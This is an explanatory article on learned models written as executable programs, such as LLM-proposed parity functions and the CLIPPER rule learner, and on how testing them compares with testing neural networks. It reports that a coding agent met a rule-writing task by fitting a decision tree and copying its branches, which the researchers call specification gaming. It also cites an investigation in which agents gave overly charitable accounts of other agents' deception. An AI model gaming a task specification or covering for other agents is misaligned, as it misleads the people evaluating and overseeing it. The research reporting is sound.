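# Learned models that are executable programs: how they can be tested, probed and edited, and how they compare with neural weights

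## What does it mean for a learned model to be a program?

In machine learning, a model is a procedure that takes an input and returns a prediction or a decision, such as whether an email is spam, how warm tomorrow will be, or which way to steer. A developer chooses the general form of the procedure, and a training algorithm fills in the rest from examples. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, training sets numbers called weights, which determine every output. A large network has billions of them. A learned model can also be a program, meaning source code in a language such as Python that a search procedure found and kept because it fits the examples.

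Networks usually get their weights from stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The weights start out random. The algorithm runs the network on a few examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. The trained network gives good answers, but its weights are a long list of numbers that contains no formula a person could read as the rule.

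Good answers on the training examples are little evidence that a model will work on new inputs, because a lookup table of those examples would also score perfectly on them. Developers therefore hold out some examples, which they don't use to propose or select the model, and score the finished model on them. These held-out examples normally come from the same distribution as the training examples, where a distribution specifies how likely each possible input is. A good held-out score doesn't guarantee good performance on inputs that differ systematically and so lie outside that distribution, such as longer strings or patients from another country.

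### One rule, written two ways

A small task illustrates the contrast between code and weights. The input is a string of ten bits, and the label is the parity of the bits at three positions, say the second, fifth and ninth. The label is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. In the string 0110100010 all three are 1, so the label is 1. Flipping the fifth bit changes the label to 0. The learner sees only strings with their labels and isn't told which positions matter. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is equally likely. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this task at lengths from 10 to 100 bits.

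Parity is awkward to learn because partial clues do not exist. Among all strings with a 1 in fifth place, exactly half have the label 1, and the same holds for any other single position and for any pair. Yet the rule itself fits on one line of Python:

```
def label(bits): return sum(bits[i] for i in (1, 4, 8)) % 2
```

Python counts positions from zero, so 1, 4 and 8 refer to the second, fifth and ninth bits. The last operation takes the remainder after division by two.

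A small network for the same task might have ten inputs, a middle layer of sixteen units and one output. Each middle unit multiplies the ten input bits by its own ten weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted sum of these sixteen values plus a constant, and anything above one half counts as the label 1. The network has 193 adjustable numbers.

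Three middle units would be enough if someone set the weights by hand. Each unit would have weight 1 on the three relevant positions and 0 everywhere else. Their constants would be 0, −1 and −2, and the output would combine their results with weights 1, −2 and 2. When all three bits are 1, the units pass on 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. When two of the bits are 1, they pass on 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 0. A patient reader could recover the rule from these weights. Training rarely produces weights this simple. It stops at one of a vast number of settings that give right answers, typically with none of the 193 numbers at zero and the rule spread over many units.

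The difference between the program and the network shows when something needs correcting. *Knowledge as Code* (Monperrus, 2026) compares code with language-model weights as carriers of knowledge, and one of its tests is whether a person can correct one piece without changing the rest. If the seventh bit turns out to matter too, a person can correct the program by adding a 6 to the list of positions. The network has no obvious place to make that correction, and the usual remedy is more training. Some direct edits to the weights are possible, though. Exchanging the weights attached to the fifth and sixth inputs moves the rule exactly from the fifth bit to the sixth, whether or not anyone understands the rest of the network.

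### What counts as a learned program

A learned program is executable source code that a search selected because it fits data or earns reward. It must also make the prediction or decision itself when it runs, without calling a language model. The parity function above qualifies if a search found it from labelled strings, but not if someone who already knew the rule typed it.

Singhal and colleagues had a language model propose candidate functions, kept whichever made the fewest errors on a second set of examples, and wrote that the result "can be unit-tested, stress-tested out of distribution, and re-run or edited". For the parity function, a unit test would check that the code gives a stated output for a stated input, such as 1 for 0110100010. An out-of-distribution stress test might use strings of 100 bits. Anybody with a copy can run the function again and get the same answers, or edit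 it by typing changes into the code.

It is less clear how much of this depends on the model being code. A trained network can also be re-run, or tried on a chosen input, or on a longer one if its design permits. Any advantage of code must come from what testers can see before they choose their tests, and from what an edit leaves unchanged. A one-line program about three bits is also close to the most favorable case for code.

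A neural network also executes, so the word "executable" does not by itself separate programs from networks. Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, granted that one could regard a trained network as a synthesized program but thought it "a stretch". A network has no compact source code and no explicit control flow, meaning loops and if-statements. They saw the missing control flow as a practical handicap, because a loop that runs to the end of its input works at any length, whereas recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item, can struggle with sequences longer than those in training. Singhal and colleagues make the same distinction by telling the language model that its function "should not be a trainable model". Without that instruction, a Python file wrapped around a network would count as a program. The distinction is still not sharp. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen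 (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, learn rule sets from examples in which every rule has a numerical weight, and programs that control simulated robots often contain tuned constants. In these cases, though, a reader can at least find each number and see what it multiplies.

Ordinary software is executable and makes its own decisions, but it was not selected using data. A programmer or language model writes it from a description of what it should do, and the code is correct if it matches that description. Monperrus draws a related distinction between knowledge that was written down before someone encoded it and knowledge that comes from running code against the world. One short file can contain both. In an invented example, code for a radiotherapy machine takes the rate at which water weakens the beam from a physics table and the output of that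 particular machine from a detector reading.

The two distinctions do not quite match. When Singhal and colleagues supplied 100-digit numbers labeled prime or not prime, the search ended at the Miller–Rabin test, an algorithm that mathematicians had written down long before. The program still counts as learned, because the search selected it using the labels rather than a specification.

A verbal explanation of a network is not a learned program, because the network still makes the decisions. A language model can describe in English why a network classified a picture as it did, but the description may be wrong. Researchers call a description faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. An explanation written in code can also be unfaithful. *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) recorded a neural network playing the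 video game Pong and fitted a short program to its behaviour. That program is a description as long as the network moves the paddle. If the program moves the paddle instead, it becomes a learned program, and faithfulness is largely no longer a concern, because the text that a person reads (apart from comments and variable names) is the text that the machine runs.

A ten-line script can simply send each message to a language model and return the verdict. The script is easy to read, but reading it doesn't show how the model reaches that verdict. In the classifiers of Kumar and colleagues, the language model has finished its work before the first new case arrives. They cite a case where this mattered. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI systems, had to sort a body of messages while investigating a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They worked with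 AI agents to write simple text patterns to sort them. The agents could have judged the messages directly, but the same investigation had found that they tended to give "an overly charitable picture" of other agents' reasoning and deception.

### From expert systems to coding agents

Readable decision rules have a long history in AI. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies built expert systems, which were collections of if-then rules that programmers wrote after questioning specialists. A famous one, R1 (later renamed XCON), configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, but it was hard to maintain. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that it had up to 6,000 rules and cites DEC's estimate that 40–50% of the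 product knowledge changed every year, which made maintenance "an expensive process". The system was too complex for one person, so DEC split the rules into modules and let maintainers specialise.

Weng (2026), in the blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients*, describes how such systems decay. Someone adds a rule to fix case A, case B breaks the next day, someone adds another if-statement, and before long nobody dares delete anything. Weng thinks hand-written rule systems lost out more because they were hard to maintain than because the rules themselves were weak. The DEC record supports the claim that they were hard to maintain. It gives weaker support to the claim that this is why they lost out, since Wright and colleagues, who faced product changes at a similar pace at AT&T, responded with a better language for writing down product knowledge and kept going.

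Expert systems were programs that people wrote by hand, while rule learners produce programs from data. Two classic rule learners, RIPPER (1995) and SLIPPER (1999), search a table of examples for short combinations of conditions, such as "over 40 and has a degree", that pick out one class. The output is a small set of rules that runs by itself, so it already meets all three conditions for a learned program.

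Other researchers wanted whole programs. In 1977 Summers derived programs in the language LISP from a few pairs of inputs and outputs by looking for the recurrence that connects them. As *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, recounts, finding general recursive programs from so few examples was computationally intractable, and the early systems mostly stayed in universities. Programming by example, as this approach came to be known, reached ordinary office workers with FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that infers a text transformation from examples the user types. (The names in this literature are treacherous. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) lists "program induction" as a common synonym for the whole area, and also reports a usage that confines it to networks which merely imitate a program's behaviour.)

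Systems of this kind often search in a domain-specific language, a small programming language restricted to the operations a task needs. For the ten-bit strings, a language whose only statement is "the parity of these three positions" contains just 120 programs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. But the language cannot express any other kind of rule, such as "the string contains 0111".

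The same idea carried over to reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. A program that chooses the agent's actions is called a programmatic policy. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), such a program takes the environment's state and returns an action, using arithmetic, comparisons and a library of standard engineering controllers. One of these is the PID controller, which computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

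The difficulty of searching for programs held this work back. Gaunt and colleagues compared several ways of finding a program from examples, and gradient descent, which works well for training neural weights, did clearly worse than conventional constraint solvers. A year later, Penkov and Ramamoorthy observed that the solvers and evolutionary methods of the time tended to scale poorly, which often limited them to narrow classes of programs.

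Language models trained on large amounts of code offered another way to search, because they can propose plausible programs directly in a general-purpose language. To isolate the effect of that change, Kumar and colleagues kept SLIPPER's procedure and replaced only the search for the next rule with a coding model. With both versions limited to samples of 100 examples per round, the coding model modestly reduced average error on tabular tasks at 1,200 training examples, from 23.4% to 22.5%. The margin was much larger on text classification. They attribute the improvement to background knowledge. Unlike SLIPPER, a language model has some information about what a column called "income" is likely to mean.

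A coding agent, a language model that writes, runs and revises code in a loop, can take on the upkeep as well as the search. Weng, who had one build game-playing programs without training any network, argues that agents "change that maintenance curve" because they can read the record of a failure, repair the rule and rerun the old tests, so rules that once took too much work to maintain become worth keeping. This is one engineer's argument from work in simulated environments, and it fits some of DEC's troubles better than others. Easier editing plainly helps a rule set keep up with products that change every year. Keeping thousands of rules consistent with one another is harder, and depends on whether the tests catch damage that a repair does elsewhere.

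## How can a program be learned from examples?

One way to learn a program is to show a language model some labelled examples, ask for a function that fits them, and test the function on examples the model has not seen. LLM-PV (short for "propose and verify"), which Singhal and colleagues tried on the parity task, adds little to this procedure. It is a new version of an old idea, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks from a set of candidate rules the one that makes the fewest errors on data. The hard part has always been finding good candidates. *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* (Galanti, 2026) describes language models as "search priors", meaning that they supply educated guesses about which programs are worth trying.

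### Propose, run, select

The procedure splits 200 labelled examples in half. The first hundred, the training set, go into a prompt that asks a language model for a concise Python function that reproduces the labels. The model returns only code. The procedure makes the same request up to five times and discards duplicates and functions that crash or give no answer on any of the 200 examples. It then runs the remaining functions on the other hundred examples, the validation set, and returns the one with the fewest errors.

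The language model receives no information about the validation set. It therefore cannot use errors on that set to repair its five candidates, but the set remains a fair check on all of them.

Five programs are very few to try, but the best results came from GPT-5-Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model that was allowed to run its own code before answering. It could therefore search the training set at length before proposing a program. In one recorded session on the parity of ten hidden positions, it began with simple guesses and ended with a system of linear equations. Each example fixes whether a certain sum of unknowns is odd or even, so 100 strings of 100 bits give 100 equations in 100 unknowns, one unknown per position. Standard elimination solves them almost instantly. With random strings there are nearly always one, two or four solutions, and the right one is recognizable because it uses only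 ten positions.

### What the theory guarantees

Singhal and colleagues start from a classical result on why short programs need few examples. Suppose a program gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The chance that it still gets m randomly drawn examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). In a language with |Σ| symbols there are at most |Σ|^L programs of length L, so the chance that even one of them is this bad and fits every example is below |Σ|^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives [L log|Σ| + log(1/δ)]/m, with natural logarithms. Nobody knows the right length in advance, and spreading the risk δ over all possible lengths adds a small term. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

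error ≤ [L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)] / m

for every program of length L that fits all m examples. The length of the input does not appear in the formula. Nor does it matter how anyone found the program.

The one-line parity function for ten-bit strings has 59 characters. With the 128 symbols of the ASCII alphabet, L log|Σ| is about 286, and at δ = 0.05 the second term adds 12, for a total of 298. The error bound is this total divided by the number of examples, so 1,000 examples guarantee an error below 30%. With 200 examples the bound is 149%, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error below 1% would take about 30,000 examples.

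The guarantee is also too weak to be useful in the experiments. Singhal and colleagues list the accuracy that the formula guarantees for several tasks, and their figures for ten-position parity imply a bracket of about 533 if program length is measured in characters, or 235 if it is measured in Python tokens (names, numbers and symbols). At m = 200, the bound on the error is then 2.7 or 1.2, but an error rate can never exceed 1. With the character count, the guarantee is no better than coin-flipping until there are more than 1,000 examples. The theory gives a good reason to expect short programs to generalize, but it does not certify any program that LLM-PV found from 200 examples.

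The obvious way to find a program that fits the examples is to try all programs in order of length and stop at the first that fits. This is impractical because it takes on the order of |Σ|^L attempts, where |Σ| is the number of available characters and L is the program's length. For a program of 59 ASCII characters, that is about 10^124 attempts. A language model shortens the search because it mostly proposes plausible code. If a fraction p of its proposals are good enough, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, however many programs exist.

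A second guarantee covers this kind of search. With k candidates and a validation set of size m_val, the selected program has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ ε + 2√(log(4k/δ) / (2m_val))

provided that k is large enough for a program with error at most ε to turn up. For k = 5, δ = 0.05 and 100 validation examples, the square-root term with its factor of two is 0.35. Even if one of the candidates is perfect, the formula promises only that the selected program is right at least 65% of the time. And five attempts are enough only if p is at least 0.52, so more than half of the model's proposals must already be good. Nobody can check that beforehand.

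The formula covers programs with any validation score, so it overestimates the possible error of perfect ones. A program that errs on more than 4.6% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of being correct on all 100 random examples. With five candidates, the risk of accepting such a program on a perfect validation score is below 5%. Singhal and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by scoring each selected program on 10,000 further examples that were not used to propose or select it. A program that makes no mistakes on those has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.03%.

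For networks, by contrast, Singhal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of examples needed. SGD needs a signal about which way to move each weight, and parity offers no partial clues. Their theorem covers a simplified form of SGD that changes one weight at a time, always uses fresh examples and stores each example's contribution to the gradient in b bits. Let N be the number of possible sets of hidden positions. To reliably reduce the error to 25%, whichever set is the true one, this algorithm needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as √N / 2^b.

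There are N ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring constants, 8-bit gradients reduce the requirement to 16,000 examples and 16-bit gradients to about 60. Networks commonly train with 16 bits or more, so the theorem rules out almost nothing for ten positions. It is more informative about how the difficulty grows, since √N rises to 3 × 10^14 with fifty hidden positions. The evidence that ordinary training fails on the ten-position task is experimental. A network with 75 million weights, trained on 100,000 examples for 1,000 passes, fitted them almost perfectly but scored 50.7% on new strings.

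### Scores on inputs of length 100

Singhal and colleagues used thirteen tasks with two balanced classes, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent for inputs of length 100. The last column gives the best result from six networks. These are three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, each trained once from random weights and once from its released weights (fine-tuning).

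| Task | LLM-PV, GPT-5 with tools | LLM-PV, GPT-5 without tools | GPT-5 with tools, asked for labels | Best of six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | 100 | 100 | 99 | 52.2 |
| Parity of the first half | 100 | 51.1 | 88 | 51.3 |
| Parity of 3 hidden positions | 100 | 50.1 | 75 | 54.3 |
| Parity of 10 hidden positions | 100 | 50.4 | 79 | 51.3 |
| Contains a fixed pattern (zeros, then ones) | 100 | 78.4 | 51 | 61.5 |
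| Contains a fixed pattern (10101010) | 100 | 64.7 | 51 | 59.4 |
| Palindrome | 100 | 50.0 | 91 | 51.6 |
| Balanced brackets of two kinds | 100 | 79.9 | 59 | 52.7 |
| Parity after a cellular-automaton step | 100 | 50.2 | 46 | 50.8 |
| Prime number | 100 | 52.9 | 62 | 58.9 |
| Number plus 47 is prime | 80.6 | 64.0 | 56 | 60.3 |
| Graph has many separate parts | 96.9 | 51.0 | 51 | 65.7 |
| Parity of the SHA-256 hash | 50.1 | 50.2 | 46 | 51.2 |

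The cellular-automaton task replaces each bit with the result of a fixed formula applied to that bit and its two neighbours, then takes the parity of the new string. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. In the prime-number task, all inputs end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which removes the easiest shortcut, rejecting numbers by their last digit.

With tools, GPT-5 reached 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight. Without tools, GPT-5 reached 100% only on the parity of all bits. Its failure to reach 100% on palindromes is the oddest result, because it can write a palindrome check in one line. The near-misses in the data differ from a palindrome by a single flipped bit, and apparently the model did not spot the symmetry by reading 100 long strings. It did find the symmetry when it could run code on the examples. Open-weight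 models of around 30 billion weights, which had no tools, had isolated successes but otherwise scored near chance.

The comparison with networks is lopsided because it sets a network with a billion or so weights, trained on 200 labels, against a much larger model that has read a great deal of code and mathematics, has tools, and can take up to 20 minutes per proposal. Some details do favor the networks. Singhal and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings by test performance, which can only raise the networks' scores, and a sweep over learning rates and batch sizes still left ten-position parity at chance. But the last column doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from using code and how much from using a stronger model.

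The column before it is a better control. The same GPT-5, with tools, received the labelled examples and had to label new inputs directly. It did well on palindromes and some parity tasks, but stayed close to chance on several other tasks for which it could find an exact program when asked for one. So a good part of the gain comes from asking for a program and checking it. The control used only 100 test inputs, which leaves a margin of about ten percentage points either way. Direct labelling was also slower, since each new label needed a fresh call that took 54 seconds on average, while a finished program answered in about a fifth of a second.

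Two general-purpose research agents, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, also had GPT-5 and tools, but mostly scored near chance. They usually build standard machine-learning models, so this again suggests that the form of the answer matters. The MLAgentBench figures may be unreliable, though, because it scored 31.6% on palindromes, and reversing every answer would have scored 68.4%. A result so far below chance looks more like a broken run than a failure to learn.

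The large gap closes on ordinary tables. Singhal and colleagues tried five public datasets, covering incomes, mushrooms, diabetes, pulsars and chess endgames, again with 100 training and 100 validation rows. They rescaled and shifted every column by random amounts to stop the language model from recognizing the data. LLM-PV was the most accurate method only on the mushroom data, with 72.2% against 70.8% for a random forest. Its average over all five datasets was 80.7%, compared with 81.2% for TabPFN, a network pretrained on small tables, and 79.4% for random forests. This is a respectable result for five tries at a short function, but there was no jump like the earlier one from 50% to 100%, probably because no short rule fits these datasets exactly.

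### Inference or recall?

A language model trained on many textbooks may recognize a task rather than learn it from the examples. The thirteen tasks make it partly possible to tell which has happened.

Singhal and colleagues drew the ten hidden positions at random, so the model could not have learned them in training and had to find them from the data. Identifying one set among 1.7 × 10^13 takes about 44 bits of information, and ten labels provide at most ten bits, which is too few. LLM-PV scored 49.3% with ten examples and 100% with 100 examples. The idea that the label might be a parity and the method for solving the equations came from the model's training.

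For primality, by contrast, the final program was a Miller–Rabin test, which took nothing from the examples except the hint that primality was the property to test. Even that hint required more than ten examples, since with ten LLM-PV again scored at chance. The version with 47 added was meant to make primality harder to recognize, and accuracy fell to 80.6%. Across five rewordings of the prompt, it ranged from 77.9% to 86.7%. Singhal and colleagues interpret the high score as evidence that the method often finds a transferable computational structure. That seems generous, because the exact rule would have scored 100%. On the ordinary primality task, a program that only tried dividing by 3, 7 and the other primes up to 29 would score about 80%.

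The method fails on the SHA-256 task. The rule is short here too, since Python's standard library computes the hash. If the model had ever proposed the right function, the validation set would have confirmed it, because random guessing gets all 100 labels right with probability 2^−100. But the examples give no partial hint of the rule, and nothing else made it a likely guess.

This dependence on the proposer is a general weakness of the approach. Barke, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues note in *HYSYNTH* that language models often fail to write fully correct programs in unfamiliar settings, so they instead use the model to guide a conventional search through a domain-specific language. Singhal and colleagues themselves expect the share of good proposals to shrink as programs get longer or differ more from what the model has seen.

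### Learning one rule at a time

For messy data, it makes sense to request less from the language model at once. CLIPPER, the rule learner of Kumar and colleagues, prompts the model for a single rule, checks it, and then prompts for another to cover the cases not yet handled. Its outer loop comes from SLIPPER and uses boosting, which combines many weak rules, each learned with more weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong.

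Every training example carries a weight, and the weights add up to one. In each round CLIPPER draws up to 100 examples, favoring those with high weight, and puts them in a prompt with their labels and column names. The model returns a Python function that picks out a cluster of examples of one class, the positive class. On tables the function should be a single chain of conditions joined by "and". CLIPPER then runs it on all the training data, including examples the model did not see, and adds up the weight p of the positive examples it covers and the weight q of the negative ones. The rule's own weight is

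α = ½ log[(p + ε) / (q + ε)], with ε = 1/(2n)

where n is the number of training examples. (This ε only prevents division by zero and has nothing to do with the error rates above.) If CLIPPER keeps the rule, it multiplies the weight of each covered positive example by e^(−α) and of each covered negative one by e^α, and rescales so that the total is one again.

One of the published runs predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. In the first round, the model tried a rule for married people with at least a bachelor's degree who work 40 hours or more. The rule covered high earners with a total weight of 0.141 and low earners with a total weight of 0.021. The model then added the condition "aged 30 or over", which lowered the weight of the covered low earners to 0.016 and left that of the high earners unchanged, and submitted this version. With 250 training examples, ε is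 0.002 and α is 1.04. The covered high earners then counted about a third as much as before, and the covered low earners 2.8 times as much.

CLIPPER keeps a proposed rule only if its √p − √q is larger than the same figure for adjusting the default, a constant that applies to everybody. Later in the same run, the model proposed a rule for married managers who work 40 hours or more. The rule covered two and a half times as much positive weight as negative but failed this test, so CLIPPER adjusted the default instead.

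To classify a new person, the finished program adds the default to the weights of all the rules that apply and predicts the positive class if the sum is above zero. To see why the program gave a particular answer, a reader needs to look only at the default and the few rules that applied.

Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER on eight public tables, with tasks such as predicting strokes or customers who cancel a phone contract. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and a learning run cost about four cents. With both learners limited to samples of 100 examples, CLIPPER's small lead held at all nine training sizes. But SLIPPER has no need of samples, because its search can go through all the rows. Against that stronger version, with a tool that let the model query p and q for any condition, CLIPPER led by 23.2% to 23.9% at 250 training examples and trailed by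 22.2% to 21.3% at 2,000. (These averages leave out the smallest of the eight tables.)

Showing the model more examples did not help. On a separate set of development tables, raising the sample from 100 to 400 examples increased the error slightly, from 20.5% to 20.9%. Adding statistics to the prompt did help. In the most successful variant, CLIPPER's prompt included as hints the best single condition for each column, which SLIPPER's search had found. With these hints, CLIPPER beat SLIPPER at eight of the nine sizes, losing only at 2,000 examples. The language model seems to be good at guessing which conditions belong together but poor at counting.

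### How much the names matter

If CLIPPER's advantage comes from background knowledge, it should shrink when names no longer indicate what the data are about. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replacing the names of datasets, columns, categories and classes with arbitrary identifiers, while keeping the numbers the same. A column called "age" might become "a01", and "married" might become "v1".

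Without the names, the language model's average error over all eight tables at 250 training examples rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. That is worse than SLIPPER, a search procedure from 1999, which had an average error of 23.1% on the same tables with the same number of examples and all the rows. The language model's advantage over SLIPPER on these tables therefore came from using the meanings of the words.

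The effect varied between tables. Error rose by 3.3 points for predicting whether water is safe to drink and by 2.7 points for predicting cancelled phone contracts. It fell by 2.2 points for predicting which pupils go to college. This suggests that background knowledge can also mislead, but the evidence is weak because the uncertainty is 1.1 points. The test probably understates the role of knowledge, because a column of whole numbers between 17 and 90 still looks like ages whatever its name.

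Text gives a language model more information to use. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER and SLIPPER on five datasets of spam and product or film reviews. When both learners could only use conditions that test whether a given word occurs, CLIPPER's error with 750 training examples was 16.4% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. CLIPPER's error fell to 14.8% when it could also use regular expressions (patterns that match stretches of text) on the raw messages.

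The model may have seen these old public datasets during training, so a further test used abstracts of economics papers, labelled by whether the paper uses machine learning, with labels that appeared only after the model's training data ended. With 750 examples and the raw text, CLIPPER had an error rate of 6.9%, compared with 8.4% for SLIPPER. With word conditions only, CLIPPER's error rate rose to 9.0%, slightly worse than SLIPPER's. With 100 examples, CLIPPER was well ahead even when limited to word conditions, with an error rate of 9.7% against 14.0%. This is what one would expect if prior knowledge compensates for a lack of data. When data are plentiful, most of the remaining gain comes from allowing richer rules than word conditions.

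Knowledge did not always lead to higher accuracy, even on text. One task was to choose which of 55 medical calculators to use, given a patient's notes. At the largest training size, SLIPPER with all the data overtook CLIPPER, with 30.9% of answers correct against 28.5%.

### Does the procedure matter more than the model?

Kumar and colleagues also asked the same small model to write a complete classifier in one go. With 1,200 examples, its error was 24.8%, compared with 22.4% for the classifier built rule by rule. A simpler scheme than boosting, which removes the examples that a rule covers before asking for the next rule, had an error of 22.5%, so boosting was not essential. Changing the language model inside CLIPPER also made little difference. The results for six models, five from Anthropic and Google and one from the open-weight Qwen family, were within 1.5 points of one another.

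A comparison with RuleChef, another system in which a language model writes rules, supports the same conclusion. RuleChef starts with a small set of rules and revises them to fix mistakes. When both systems used the same model and learned from 200 bank customer queries, RuleChef misclassified 39.7% of new queries and CLIPPER misclassified 8.0%. RuleChef tended to replace its first rules with one broad pattern per category, and the revised rules together matched only about half of the test queries.

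The finished rule sets are usually small. Across the variants and training sizes that Kumar and colleagues report, the median number of rules lies between 4.5 and 13.5. At 2,000 examples, SLIPPER kept 8.9 rules on average and CLIPPER between 9.6 and 17.4, with more rules in the variants that received hints. Some runs produced as many as 74 rules. A single rule can be long, too. When the task was to extract values such as age or blood sodium from medical notes, the rules were Python functions that could also do arithmetic, such as turning "233 k/μL" into 233,000. In a typical setting, the complete program for one kind of value had about 80 lines. These programs scored 93.7 on a measure that combines missed and wrong values, close to the 95.3 scored by a set of patterns that the researchers had written with Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model.

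Kumar and colleagues also gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, asking for a short list of if-then rules. The instructions banned imported libraries from the final program but did not forbid using them during development. In 10 of 24 runs, Sol, an OpenAI model working in the company's Codex tool, installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the branches out as if-statements. The researchers call this specification gaming, because they wanted to know how well the model could write rules itself. For a user's purposes, the copied tree is still a learned program, and a good one. When the researchers repeated the runs and explicitly banned existing learning algorithms, Sol's average error on the seven larger tables rose from 20.7% to 22.9%, only 0.6 percentage points lower than that of the small model inside CLIPPER.

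## What do held-out tests and unit tests show about a learned program?

Developers usually accept a learned program based on its score on a held-out test. The score estimates the average error on inputs like those in the test, but it does not show which inputs the program gets wrong. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand gets the same score whether its errors are random or fall on the inputs that matter most.

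A unit test checks a single case, which its author can choose because it is rare or important. Passing the test gives almost no evidence about the program's average error. A property-based test generates many inputs and checks a condition that must hold for all of them, for example that a sorting function returns a list of the same length as its input. A metamorphic test compares the outputs for related inputs. For example, a palindrome checker should give the same answer for a string and its reverse. These tests don't require known correct answers, so they can use invented inputs when labelled examples are scarce.

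None of these tests requires source code. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, applied metamorphic tests to neural networks that predict the cheapest way to run an electricity grid. They wrote 13 relations that the predictions should satisfy. For example, renumbering the grid's nodes should not change the prediction for any physical device. All 17 of the models and processing pipelines they tested violated at least six relations. Fifteen of the 17 had random weights, so this is mostly a result about network designs, but the two trained models failed as well. The researchers then looked for the causes in one trained model, GridSFM-Open. Although the tests covered the whole system, the faults they could identify were in the ordinary source code that prepares data for the network, where the first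 discrepancies arose. These faults were a likely indexing bug and three unreliable ways of computing features.

### What code adds to testing

Suppose that the search for the parity rule had returned this function:

```
def label(bits):
    answer = sum(bits[i] for i in (1, 4, 8)) % 2
    if all(bits[:8]): return 1 - answer
    return answer
```

The program gives the right label unless the first eight bits are all 1, in which case it always gives the wrong one. Programmers routinely use branch coverage tools, which record which branches of the code ran during the tests. If no test string began with eight 1s, the tool shows that the return on the third line never ran, and the tester can write a string that triggers it.

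A network has no direct equivalent. In the small network with sixteen middle units, a tester could record which units were active for each string. But there could be as many as 1,024 different patterns, one for every ten-bit string, and none corresponds to a condition that a person can read. Covering every pattern might mean testing every input.

A tester can also call the parts of a program separately. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write game programs with separate functions for the legal moves, the effect of a move, the end of the game and the final score. For tic-tac-toe, a script compared one such program with the true rules on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no mismatch that could affect play. The legal-moves function still listed moves in 880 positions where the game was already over, but this is harmless because a player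 never calls the function after the game ends.

A program can pass tests of one function while another function is wrong. In a second version of tic-tac-toe, neither player can see the centre square, and Aguilar Martín left this rule out of the prompt. The resulting program correctly predicted the effect of every tested move, but those tests never called the function that describes what a player can see, and that function was right in only 2% of cases.

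A smaller advantage of programs is that their runs can be repeated exactly. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict how websites, terminals and other text environments respond to an agent, gives reproducibility as a reason to write such a model as code. It compares the code with a language model that writes out its prediction, often with some randomness. An ordinary classifier network also repeats its answers, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

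Coverage has one important gap. If the code should contain a rule and doesn't, there is no branch for the tool to list.

### How often random tests miss a fault

A fault that affects a fraction r of inputs escapes N independent random tests with probability (1 − r)^N, which is also the expression behind the bound for short programs. The faulty parity function fails only when the first eight input bits are all 1, so r is 1/256. Singhal and colleagues gave LLM-PV 200 labelled examples, and the chance that none of them would distinguish this function from the correct one is (255/256)^200, or about 46%. It takes 766 tests to bring that chance below 5%. With the 10,000 further examples they used for their final scores, the chance of missing the fault is practically zero.

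The same formula also gives how common a fault can be if N tests have found none. Setting (1 − r)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives roughly 3/N, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after 200 clean tests, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.5%. Small tests rule out much less. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that programs simulating three environments were exact on 24 out of 24 runs of twenty steps each. The 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 0.86, so the programs could still fail in as many as one run in seven.

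In practice, some learned programs have small faults. On one of LLM-PV's tasks, finding a fixed pattern in strings of length 25, the selected program was right on 98.9% of new strings. A program with that accuracy has about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score on the 100 validation examples.

Metamorphic tests can make up for a shortage of labels. Someone who knows that the first bit is irrelevant can flip it and check that the answer stays the same. This exposes the fault in the parity function whenever the next seven bits are all 1, which happens in one string out of 128. A computer can in moments generate and check 10,000 unlabeled pairs of strings that differ only in the first bit.

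A computer can try all 1,024 ten-bit strings, so there is no need to sample them. For longer inputs, covering every case takes a proof. The 3/N rule applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If users send the program strings that begin with eight 1s more often than random sampling would, a random test with no failures no longer limits how often the program fails on their inputs.

### A program that passed its test and lost its games

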